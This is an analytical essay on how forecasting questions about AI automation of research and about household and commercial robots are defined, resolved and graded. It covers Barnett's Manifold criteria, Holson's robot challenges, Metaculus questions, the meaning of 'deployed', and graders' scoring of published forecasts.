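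Researchers can disagree about how much time automating the same task would save them. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers what would follow if AI could do certain engineering tasks by itself. One task was to replace a language model's attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to each other, with a more efficient version, then retrain and test the model. One researcher, who had spent at least a month on such variants, said that a model able to do this would automate 60% of their time. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

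By Amdahl's law, removing 60% of the work would make the first researcher 2.5 times as fast. If the second saved five working days in a six-month project, they would be only about 1.04 times as fast. Both were responding to the same task, so part of their disagreement was about what the job consists of, not how good AI would become.

The interviews date from 2024, and the participants' forecasts of AI's abilities are well out of date. One participant's extremely optimistic upper limit was a productivity gain of 20% to 50% within five years. The participants' descriptions of research work are probably less dated. Creating hypotheses and planning seemed to take little time compared with coding and debugging, but they were just as essential. If automation were measured in hours, AI could therefore appear to have automated nearly all the research before it could choose a worthwhile experiment.

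### Five verdicts on one laboratory

Without AI, a hypothetical laboratory would spend 80% of its research time coding, running and analysing experiments, and the other 20% deciding what to try. Its agents do the first part 20 times as fast and leave the second unchanged, so research goes 4.2 times as fast as it would without them. If the whole technical staff left, the agents would carry on but choose worse experiments, and progress would slow by 40%, to 2.5 times the pace of the staff working without AI. On a version of Epoch AI's list with exactly 60 tasks, the agents reach at least level 4 on 54 and level 2 on the rest.

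| Possible definition | What is true of the laboratory | Is research automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress would slow by less than 25% without the staff (Cotra, January) | It would slow by 40% | No |
| The company would rather lose its staff than its agents (Cotra, August) | Agents alone make 2.5 times as much progress as people alone | Yes, if only progress counts |
| The progress multiplier is 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for a superhuman researcher | It is 4.2 | No |
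| AI does 90% of Epoch AI's tasks at level 4 or above | It does 54 of 60 | Yes |
| AI does every task at level 5 | Six tasks are at level 2 | No |

Epoch AI set no threshold for full automation, so the last two rows are examples of thresholds a question writer might choose. The multiplier is an expected effect of a superhuman researcher, not part of its definition.

One verdict can also change without the others. If the agents got better at choosing experiments on their own, so that losing the staff would slow progress by only 20%, the laboratory would pass Cotra's January test. Its multiplier could still be 4.2 if the staff kept choosing the experiments. If the agents coded 100 times as fast instead of 20 times, the multiplier would rise only to 4.8, and the ratings of the six remaining tasks would not change.

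The laboratory's managers could produce the ratings from work records and interviews, and estimate the multiplier by having some teams work without agents for a few months. They could only guess at the 40% unless they had all staff stop working.

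## Questions about what a household robot can do

Household chores are much easier to observe than the progress a laboratory would make without its staff. But a robot that loads a dishwasher once in its maker's kitchen may fail in another home, so a question about household robots has to specify how often the robot must succeed, in whose home, and with how much human help.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the stricter of the two Metaculus AGI questions, tried to do this in the Manifold market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*. Traders bet on whether anyone will develop such a robot before January 1, 2030.

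### Barnett's criteria

| Clause | What the robot must do | What the clause shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Work autonomously in a variety of homes, coping with furniture, pets, doorways, several levels, different floors and fragile objects | Teleoperated robots, and robots that work only in a mock kitchen |
| Range | At least five of six "complete chores": cleaning, laundry, dishwashing, cooking, care of indoor plants and basic pet care | Vacuum cleaners and towel-folding machines |
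| Adaptation | Learn a household's routines, follow specific instructions and respond to spoken and unspoken cues | Robots that repeat a fixed routine |
| Quality and speed | Do the work as well as most people, within 500% of the time they take | Careless or extremely slow robots |
| Reliability | Fail no more than 5% of the time, where a failure is any error that a person has to fix | Robots that succeed in one take out of several |
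| Safety | Recognise and avoid dangers such as fire and electrical hazards | Robots that need constant watching |
| Documentation | Have independent reviews, testimonials or high-quality case studies from real homes, with satisfied users | Promotional videos |

Barnett will resolve the market at his own discretion, possibly after consulting experts.

The range clause is stricter than it looks because a robot may skip only one of the six chores. It therefore has to do at least one of cooking and pet care, and Barnett's examples of pet care include grooming. It is also unclear how much of a chore the robot must do for it to count. When the robot maker Figure released a video of its newest humanoid in October 2025, one trader argued that ironing was the only laundry skill still missing. Another replied that "last mile problems are a real thing", and that a polished video showed little about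 whether the robot could do any of the laundry reliably.

The 5% limit is also demanding because it applies to whole chores. Barnett's laundry chore has six stages: sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing and putting away. If a robot completes each stage 95% of the time, and failures at different stages are independent, it finishes the whole chore only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). To finish the chore 95% of the time, it would need to complete each stage about 99.1% of the time.

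The word "autonomously" is important but appears only in the surroundings clause. A remote operator who does the entire chore isn't fixing the robot's error, so the reliability clause alone might not exclude a robot that a person controls throughout.

The criteria do not explicitly require the homes to be new to the robot. A developer could train a robot in ten houses and then document its performance in those same houses, which would be a "variety" of homes. Barnett could use his discretion to reject this evidence, but traders have to guess whether he would. A smaller Manifold market, *Will a robot be created*, avoids the problem by using a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The robot must enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The market stood at 80% in April 2025, with only 14 traders.

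Traders on Barnett's market also argued about whether the robot has to be on sale. The criteria set no maximum price, and one trader pointed out that they do not require the robot to be available for the public to buy. Another thought that "satisfaction among users" implied that people could at least lease it. The first replied that a few selected clients could also be satisfied users. On that reading, a million-dollar robot that works in only a dozen homes could resolve the market "yes".

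### How the forecasts moved

Barnett's market fell from 67% in January 2025 to 52% by July. It was at 53% in November and 49% in mid-December, although companies released several impressive demonstrations that year.

Part of the fall could be due to the fixed deadline. Suppose the robot had the same chance of arriving in each of the five years from January 2025, given that it had not arrived already. A forecast of 67% would then drop to about 59% after one year without the robot. But most traders presumably expected it late in the period, so an uneventful 2025 should have lowered the forecast by less. Traders therefore probably also became more sceptical, or the January price was too high. Shortly before, one trader had asked why the market had jumped from 40% to 60% since August.

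The matching Metaculus question, *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), is about a robot that can change nappies. It shows a median of August 2032 from 53 forecasters, with a quarter of the probability before late April 2029. Spreading the next quarter evenly up to the median gives about a 30% chance by the start of 2030, well below any of the 2025 prices on Manifold. The Metaculus figures are undated, so the two groups may have had different evidence, but the gap is large for forecasts of the same event.

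### Narrower tasks and a cheaper robot

Other Metaculus questions each cover a single skill. The same page gives 30 March 2027 as the median date for a machine to match a kindergartner at building with LEGO, more than five years before the median date for the general household robot. Like the model-car clause in Barnett's AGI question, this is an assembly task that a developer can set up on a table, with no pets or stairs.

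The median forecast for a robot that can change a baby's nappy was June 2040 in an earlier version of the Metaculus page and July 2041 in a later one. The later date is nine years after the median for Barnett's household robot, even though that robot must do five chores instead of one. The nappy robot has to be on sale to the general public and work "reliably and safely" without assistance. A company might build a capable robot long before it was willing to accept the legal risk of selling it, and showing that the robot was safe would mean letting it handle many real babies. The question therefore depends on regulators, insurers and parents as well as robotics. Only 18 people had forecast on it, and in the earlier version the middle half of the probability ran from 2033 to 2060.

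Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* asks whether such a robot, "capable of learning new tasks via video", will be priced under $20,000. The forecast rose from 45% to 74%. Forecasters listed "Resolution criteria uncertainties" and the fact that many robots already cost less than $20,000 among the factors making "yes" more likely. So part of the 74% may be the chance that a resolver accepts a robot the question wasn't meant to cover.

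The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid that costs $13,500, might already satisfy the wording. New Atlas reported that the G1 would learn new tasks partly by copying the actions of others. *ATLAS* (November 2026) described a system that teaches a real G1 whole-body skills from one video of a person and one instruction. The robot's tasks included carrying a box and, on the way to a sofa, picking up rubbish and putting it in a bin. But the learning system is a research project that runs partly on a separate computer and uses Claude Opus 5.5 as its agent.

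If "capable" means the robot can learn from video once somebody adds the right software, the G1 probably qualifies and the forecast should be much higher than 74%. If the robot has to do this as delivered, *ATLAS* doesn't count. A resolver would also have to decide whether the price includes the extra computer and the AI model, and how many tasks make a robot "general-purpose". Another home robot, 1X's Neo, just misses the price limit at exactly $20,000, but 1X also rents it for $500 a month.

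The question would be much clearer if it required an ordinary buyer to show the robot videos of, say, ten tasks chosen by someone else, and if it set a minimum number of successes and a price that covered everything needed. With the current wording, the rise from 45% to 74% is weak evidence that forecasters expect better robots.

### Holson's Olympics

The roboticist Benjie Holson took a different approach and published the tasks before any robot had attempted them. The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing had disappointed him, because he thought people wanted robots that do chores more than robots that fight. (The organisers may be coming round to this view. The 2026 games had 50 events, according to the robotics professor Jonathan Roberts, and Il Foglio's *Record-breaking humanoids* (2026) reports that the 2027 games will include cooking complex dishes and ironing.)

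*Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (Holson, September 2025) set fifteen tasks in five events, and Holson filmed himself doing them. A winning entry had to be an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. He reserved the right to be arbitrary about entries that broke the spirit of the challenge.

In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half, but robots completed most of the list within about three months. The table gives the results as they stood when he announced a second set of tasks.

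| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Round-knob push door: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
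| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
| Wet tasks | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Physical Intelligence is an American company that develops AI models for controlling robots. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company trained its latest general model further on each task, mostly with less than nine hours of data. A comparison model that had not first been trained on large amounts of robot data failed every task. This is good evidence that the general training helped. Holson had chosen the tasks, so the company could not pick ones that suited its robot.

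Physical Intelligence's test conditions were easier than Holson's in several ways. Some of the robots were fixed in place, although the company doubted that a mobile base would have made those tasks harder. Holson wanted the key dropped into the robot's hand, but the company's robot picked it up from a table. The gripper could not peel an orange, so the robot used a tool, and the company did not count that as a success. The company did not attempt the dress shirt because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

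These departures affect the count. Scientific American credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks, which probably includes the orange. The company's own account supports ten. Holson still lists the original version of the key task as unclaimed, so a strict judge would count nine. Whether a forecast of "at least ten by the end of 2025" came true therefore depends on the judge.

The bigger problem is reliability. Physical Intelligence reported an average success rate of 52%, which is enough for Holson because he asks for only one successful video. If a robot succeeds 52% of the time and its developer films three independent attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one works. The same robot would fail 48% of the time, far above Barnett's limit of 5%. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might be enough to make a robot fail. One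 of his readers similarly objected that, with enough demonstrations, developers could overfit most of the tasks, meaning that the robot would learn the particular set-up instead of the general skill.

Holson presented the second set of tasks, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, as a harder challenge. Commenters had complained that some robots waved a sponge around without cleaning much, so the new cleaning task requires a counter with no trace of ketchup left on it. Other tasks include frying an egg, putting a cover on a duvet and taking out the trash. Holson dropped the rule against speeding up the videos because he could not get robot companies to follow it. This will make it harder for viewers to check how long a robot took.

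After the results, Holson shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. Six years from early 2026 is close to the Metaculus median of August 2032. He explained the remaining delay by pointing to Waymo, which had cars driving on roads in 2009 but did not sell him a ride until 2024.

### Which clauses are near

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), a review for Epoch AI, rated robots on six household tasks. Rivière and Denain looked for evidence of reliability, speed, cost and what they call transfer, the ability to cope with new places and objects. Their tasks overlap with most of Barnett's chores.

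| Barnett's chore | Closest task in the review | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try |
| Laundry | Folding basic items | Validated in lab | Folding is only one stage of the chore |
| Dishwashing | Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot had done the whole job |
| Cooking | Making a sandwich, pasta and a salad | Early research stage | No robot had learned new recipes from a few demonstrations |
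| Plants | Watering | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and no evidence with new plants |
| Pet care | None | Not rated | Unknown |

Speed is probably the easiest of Barnett's requirements to meet. Rivière and Denain found that household robots were two to ten times slower than people, so many were already within his limit of five times as long as a person. Folding jeans took a robot at least ten times as long, but slowness matters less if the owner is out.

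Robots are also close to meeting the reliability clause for folding shirts. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, and one of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. DYNA Robotics ran a napkin-folding robot for 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. That is well within Barnett's 5% limit, but the range clause excludes a robot that only folds napkins.

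Of the chores the review covered, robots are furthest from being able to cook, and a robot can skip cooking only by doing pet care instead. Robots had also shown little transfer outside tidying and folding. For Barnett's market to resolve yes before 2030, robots would therefore have to become much more versatile and much more reliable within less than four years of the review.

A newer test gives some idea of progress since then. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* put language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1 for ten tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

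Astra's 61% success rate does not mean it can do 61% of housework. Forty of its 61 successes came from four tasks in which it succeeded in every episode. Three involved a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt, and the fourth was walking to a goal, which every model managed. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine and left it there. Across 90 dishwasher episodes, all the models together left only five dishes in the rack.

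Moving around a home looks close to meeting Barnett's surroundings clause, at least on one floor, but handling dishes and clothes does not. The evidence on handling is weaker, because these models had to control the robot by writing code. Anthropic found that models handled objects far better when they could supervise a policy, here a separate network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. On tasks the policy could already do, the policy did even better without the language model. A robot company would presumably use such a policy for laundry, so Astra's failure with the washing machine doesn't show that the best robots would fail.

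### What has to accompany a success rate

Reported failure rates for household robots vary widely. In *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, Ticong (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots failed 48% of the time on Holson's tasks, and DYNA's failed 0.6% of the time at folding napkins. These figures can all be right because the tasks and conditions differed.

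The number of attempts matters because a short run of successes can be luck. Astra succeeded in all ten of its conveyor episodes, but a system that fails 10% of the time has about a one in three chance of doing the same. *Language-Forcing* (2026) reports 30 trials on a real G1 for each of five tasks. Even 30 successes out of 30 would not be enough for Barnett's clause, since a robot that fails 8% of the time has about a one in twelve chance of achieving that. A robot would need 59 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 5% with the usual 95% confidence, or 295 successes in total for five chores tested separately.

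Those attempts should also take place in many homes, because a robot that succeeds 295 times in one kitchen may have learned where that kitchen's cupboards are. *Language-Forcing* states what changed between trials. Only the box's position changed in the box-carrying trials, while the door and its handle changed in the door-opening trials, so the door-opening result would be better evidence of how the robot would perform in an unfamiliar house.

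Human help can hide a robot's failures. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but the company acknowledged that many unusual situations required teleoperation. If a remote operator rescues a robot in 15 of every 100 chores, the customer may see 100 finished chores and report them all as successes. Under Barnett's rule, the robot has failed 15% of the time, three times the limit. A reviewer would need the operator's records to detect those failures.

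Testing real robots is expensive, so developers have little reason to collect all this evidence for a prediction market. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments such as RoboArena, which rank robot policies with fewer trials by comparing them with one another. A ranking can show which of two policies is better, but not whether either fails less than 5% of the time.

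## Questions about robots in commercial use

Forecasts about robots in use need different resolution rules from forecasts about ability, because a robot may be able to do housework without anyone using it for that, and a robot with a single skill may work in a factory for years. A typical vague forecast is "general-purpose robots deployed doing varied tasks" by some date, where "general-purpose", "deployed" and "varied" could each mean several things.

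Google DeepMind announced a trial from November 2026 in which humanoid robots running its models sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese report, the Apollo 2 robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers. One model tracked the workflow, while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) adds that the project is still a proof of concept.

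### "Deployed"

Companies and journalists use the word "deployment" loosely. WardsAuto wrote that an earlier Mercedes-Benz project in Berlin included the "deployment" of Apollo robots, then explained that Apollo "is being tested" for carrying components. Siemens writes that a robot called HMND 01 Alpha "was deployed" in its logistics operations. The Next Web (2026) reports that this trial lasted two weeks.

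| If "deployed" means | It includes | It leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped | A robot standing unused in a customer's laboratory | A robot that its maker keeps for its own factory |
| Sold | A robot still in its box | Rented robots, and the maker's own |
| Paid for by the user | A robot that a remote worker steers all day | Free trials |
| Working unattended | A free trial that goes well | A robot that needs a person to watch it |

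The last meaning is probably closest to what most forecasters care about, but "unattended" needs its own rule. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, counts at least three people involved in every delivery by today's food robots: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over. He says that the warehouse robots of his own company, Robust AI, have no remote operators, though workers on the spot can grab a robot and redirect it. A sensible rule would ignore the customer and the worker and limit how much the remote operator does.

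### "Varied"

DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. That is the number of tasks DeepMind tried, not the number the model does well. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. If a forecasting question required a 90% success rate, only the toolbox task would count, whereas all three would count at 50%.

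A count also needs a rule for when two tasks are different. Without one, the count depends on who writes the list. If the Apollo robots handle ten shapes of bracket, their maker could call that ten tasks, while a factory manager would call it one.

### "General-purpose"

"General-purpose" could describe a robot's body, the model that controls it, or the individual machine. Apollo 2 has arms and five-fingered hands that could do many jobs, so the Mercedes-Benz robots qualify on the first reading even though they only sort brackets. On the second reading, a hundred bench-mounted arms that each repeat one movement would count as general-purpose robots if they all ran the model that Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes as "capable of intelligently controlling any type of robot".

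The third and strictest reading requires one machine to do several jobs itself. This is surely right for a home, because a household will own one robot, not a fleet, but it is less suitable for a factory. A manufacturer might buy a flexible robot and leave it at the same station for a year because moving it wastes time. A thousand such robots at different stations could change manufacturing a great deal, but none of them would count under this reading.

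Training complicates all three readings. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*, quoting a press report from July 2026, says that DeepMind trained the previous version for its demonstrations with teleoperation, video and simulation, and that AI models could not yet do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. A robot that needs new training for each job is closer to a conventional industrial robot than it looks.

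### A draft question

The following draft question uses the strict reading of "general-purpose". Will at least 1,000 general-purpose robots be deployed and doing varied tasks in any three-month period ending before January 1, 2030?

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Robots | Individual machines of any shape, from any number of makers, outside laboratories |
| General-purpose | Each machine does all its counted tasks with the same body and the same model, without retraining in those three months. It may change tools |
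| Deployed | It does useful work on at least 40 days for whoever owns or rents it, including its maker. People steer it for at most 5% of its working time |
| Varied | It attempts at least five tasks 20 times each and completes 95% of the attempts at each task without a person correcting an error |
| Different tasks | Two tasks differ if they have different goals and involve different kinds of object |
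| Evidence | Operating records from a random sample of 100 of the machines that makers put forward, checked by an outside auditor |
| Resolver | Three roboticists with no stake in a robot company, who vote and publish their reasons. Without records, the answer is "no" |

The numbers are only illustrative. Sampling keeps the cost down. If makers put forward 1,500 machines and 80 of the 100 in the sample pass, the panel would estimate that 1,200 qualify, give or take about 120, and resolve the question "yes". The rule about missing records makes forecasting harder, since a forecaster must also estimate whether makers will open their files.

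One borderline case that would still cause arguments is a robot that asks for hints. Brooks describes remote staff at Waymo who can tell a driverless car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Suppose a warehouse robot stops at every shelf to ask whether it has found the right box, and a remote worker answers in one second. This help would take up far less than 5% of the robot's working time, yet the robot could not finish a single task alone. The panel could count each answer as correcting an error, but this would also penalize a robot for checking before it does something dangerous.

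The other case is a job with several stages. If an Apollo robot picked brackets, attached labels and pushed the full container to the line, the draft would count three tasks, because each stage has a different goal and different objects. A factory manager might see one job, supplying parts. The panel could merge stages that always follow one another, but then washing and drying dishes would count as one task for a household robot that always does both in that order.

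### Factories and warehouses

The Mercedes-Benz trial does not meet the draft question's requirements because the robots did only one task. It is unclear whether they would meet the other clauses. 凤凰网 noted that DeepMind had not disclosed how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran.

Each missing figure could change what 96% means. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, their true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. If they succeeded in 960 of 1,000, it is very unlikely to be below 94%. The definition of an attempt also matters. If an attempt is one bracket and a container holds ten, the robots would fill only about 66% of containers without a mistake (0.96¹⁰). One reader quoted by 智东西 pointed out that the remaining 4% is what counts on an assembly line.

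Siemens disclosed more about its trial in Erlangen, Germany. The HMND 01 Alpha moved 60 totes (plastic storage boxes) an hour, ran for more than eight hours and succeeded in over 90% of its autonomous attempts to pick and place them. At that speed, a 10% failure rate would mean 48 failures in an eight-hour shift, each of which might need a person to step in. "Over 90%" doesn't show whether the robot would meet the draft's 95% threshold, and the trial wouldn't qualify anyway because it was too short and covered only one kind of work. The robot ran on wheels, but its maker, a London company called Humanoid, sells it as a humanoid and also makes a two-legged version. The draft accepts robots of any shape, but a question about "humanoids" would need a rule on whether wheeled robots count.

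The robots that most clearly work unattended are designed to do much less. Brooks says a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. They would pass almost any test of "deployed", and their owners have used them for years, but they would fail a test of "varied". Without that word, the forecast would describe something that happened long ago.

### NEO and the person behind it

1X's NEO is a home humanoid meant, unlike the factory robots, to do many different chores. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported that it would reach American homes in late 2026 and that operators would control it at first because it could not yet work fully autonomously. In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator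 in a virtual reality headset.

The demonstrations are also hard to interpret. In July, 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. In *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, 钟 (2026) cites a Wired report that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. 钟 describes a business model in which AI does some tasks and remote staff do the rest, while the robots collect data that should gradually make them more capable. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) found the hands impressive but wrote that NEO still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

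None of these reports gives the figure a resolver would need most, the share of work that operators do. That share also depends on whether one counts tasks or working time. Suppose that in a day NEO fetches 18 objects by itself, at two minutes each, and an operator controls it for two 45-minute cleaning jobs. NEO completes 90% of its tasks autonomously but is autonomous for only 29% of its working time. 1X could truthfully advertise the 90%, but NEO would fail the draft question, which uses working time.

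A forecast about AI replacing household labour should count the hours of operators' time for each hour a robot works, because teleoperation moves the work from a person in the house to a person elsewhere. This ratio would also capture gradual progress, for example if one operator could look after two robots this year and twenty next year. In a question about commercial use, teleoperation arguably shouldn't matter, since the customer still receives the service she paid for and a company that earns money from it has a real business.

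### Counting robots sold

Some question writers count robot sales instead of judging what the robots do. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) asks how many humanoid robots will be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. When the question closed in November 2024, the median of 17 forecasters was about 4.7 million, and the middle half of the probability lay between 1.6 million and 11.3 million.

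These figures imply extremely fast growth. Suppose, for illustration, that makers sold 10,000 humanoids for homes in 2026. For total sales to reach 4.7 million by the end of 2030, annual sales would have to multiply by about 4.4 each year. The factor would be about 3.3 for the lower end of the range and 5.5 for the upper end. In a later version of the Metaculus page, with 23 forecasters, the median had fallen by about a quarter, to 3.47 million. This lowers the required growth factor only to about 4, so the drop may reflect little change in what people expected.

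The scheduled resolution date was a bigger problem than the forecasts. The first version set it for December 31, 2024, six years before anyone could know the answer. The later version moved it to December 31, 2029, which is still a year early. With sales growing 4.4-fold each year, more than three-quarters of the total would come in 2030. If the forecast of 4.7 million robots were exactly right, a resolver who followed the schedule would find only about 1.1 million.

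Anyone counting sales will also have to decide whether a NEO that a family rents monthly counts as sold, and whether an order with a $200 deposit counts before delivery. The phrase "for performing domestic tasks" makes the count depend on the buyer's purpose, which sales records may not show. For example, if a university buys a humanoid and a student takes it home to fold laundry, the maker probably won't know.

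It is unclear who would publish the total. A private company such as 1X doesn't have to report its sales, and a company that does may combine sales to homes, laboratories and factories. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, publishes yearly statistics on domestic robots, but it sorts them by function rather than shape, so vacuum cleaners make up most of the category. Market research firms estimate shipments of humanoids, but a shipment to a dealer isn't a sale to a household, and firms can define "humanoid" differently. The question would be more reliable if it named one publisher, one edition of its figures, and a fallback in case that publisher stopped counting.

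A sales count also misses robots that companies build for their own use. If Tesla built 50,000 of its Optimus humanoids and put them all to work in its own factories, none would count as sold. Nor does the count measure use, so a million robots that families bought and stopped using after a week would still add a million to the total.

### Predictions reviewed every January

Brooks published a table of dated predictions on January 1, 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. Brooks (2026) says in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he has never edited the predictions, but adds colours to mark each one accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Most are labelled NET, for "no earlier than", and some are labelled BY, meaning that the event will happen by the given year. After his mid-2026 review, the robot predictions stood as follows.

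| Event | Prediction | Brooks in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | No demonstration so far |
| The same as an expensive product | NET 2030 | "In real danger" |
| The same as an affordable product | NET 2035 | "In real danger" |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | NET 2028 | Accurate, judged 18 months early |
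| Deployed robots that carry packages from a van into a house | NET 2028 | Accurate, judged 18 months early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |

A NET ("no earlier than") prediction fails only if the event comes too soon. If nobody ever builds a robot that can carry a package into a house, Brooks will have been right, and so would someone who had said NET 2020. His NET predictions are therefore easy to score but a poor test of how well he judges timing. Brooks himself seems to treat the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots as the dates when he expects the products. He thinks these predictions may fail because no laboratory has shown such a robot, but under the strict definition that makes them more likely to hold. The prediction about hands is the most informative of the six because it has both an earliest and a latest date, so it could fail in either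 direction.

The two early verdicts are also forecasts, not results, because the predictions could still fail until the end of 2027. Brooks argues that there was no visible progress in the first eight of the ten years, and he may well be right.

His treatment of hidden human help is more useful to other question writers. He uses the label "hemming and hawing" when a company seems to have delivered what it promised but people are secretly doing part of the work. He later relaxed this rule for driverless taxis. He had predicted that they would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and he now counts taxis that remote staff can guide because, he says, the world has changed since 2018. He still expects the prediction to hold. But he also lists as open a prediction that no driverless taxi would take passengers between points of their own choice in a major US city before 2032. Waymo's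 cars already do this, so that prediction would probably be wrong under the relaxed rule.

In 2025 Brooks added a prediction that robots' "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", but a scorer has no way to check "pathetic". On its product page, DeepMind credits Gemini Robotics 2.5 with "human-level dexterity" in controlling a complex robot hand. As recently as July, Google DeepMind (2026) described that level as something it was still working towards, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that the earlier model succeeded 44% of the time at tying a trash bag and 40% at sealing a ziplock bag. Brooks and DeepMind could look at the same robot in 2035 and each claim to have been right. Their disagreement would be more precise if it were about a list of 20 tasks done by hand, with a person's speed and success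 rate on each as the benchmark.

### Optimus and the podcasters

Tesla's targets for Optimus are vague in a different way. All-In Predictions (2025) summarises them as limited production in 2025, possible availability to other businesses in 2026, and a consumer version several years later. By late 2025 Tesla was using some robots internally and had none on sale to consumers. That fits the first target, but "limited production" could mean ten robots or ten thousand. The 2026 target needs a rule on whether Tesla must deliver a robot to another company or only take orders. Neither target specifies what the robots must do, so a robot that only sorted battery cells, or one that an operator controlled, could satisfy both.

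The website All-In Predictions grades forecasts from the *All-In* podcast. In April 2024 two of the hosts disagreed about when home robots would arrive. Chamath Palihapitiya said that "in the next 2 or 3 years" people would have a domestic help robot for perhaps $1,000 a month. David Sacks thought it would take longer than five years. In November 2025 the site graded both predictions "inconclusive", which was correct because neither deadline had passed.

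All-In Predictions had to rewrite the remarks to grade them. It turned Palihapitiya's into a claim that general-purpose robots capable of several household tasks would be "available for home use" by around 2026–2027. That wording could give him until the end of 2027, eight months more than he had asked for. The site turned Sacks's into a claim that humanoids able to work safely in typical homes would not be "widely available" within five years. The hosts had been arguing about the same robot, but the rewritten claims no longer conflict. If a few thousand households rent a NEO in 2027 and most people still can't get one in April 2029, the site could mark both men right, provided its grader accepts a robot that a remote operator helps to run.

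## How graders score the same published forecasts differently

The *All-In* hosts never wrote resolution criteria, so the site that graded them had to write its own. Graders do the same for many published AI forecasts, and two graders can give the same text very different total scores.

The scenario *AI 2027* is a good example of graders scoring the same forecasts differently because many people have graded it. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates coding and then builds superintelligence during 2027. Some of its predictions are numbers with dates, but most are sentences in the story.

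### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It calculated a pace for each quantity, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. It concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The grade depends on the averaging method. The authors grouped 15 predictions into categories and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, so that one topic makes up almost half of a direct average. The authors preferred categories because they think computing power says less about the pace of AI progress than other measures do. That is a reasonable argument, but someone who disagreed could report a grade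 roughly ten points higher or more from the same data.

The biggest surprise was slow progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, but the scenario had a company reaching that level in June. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

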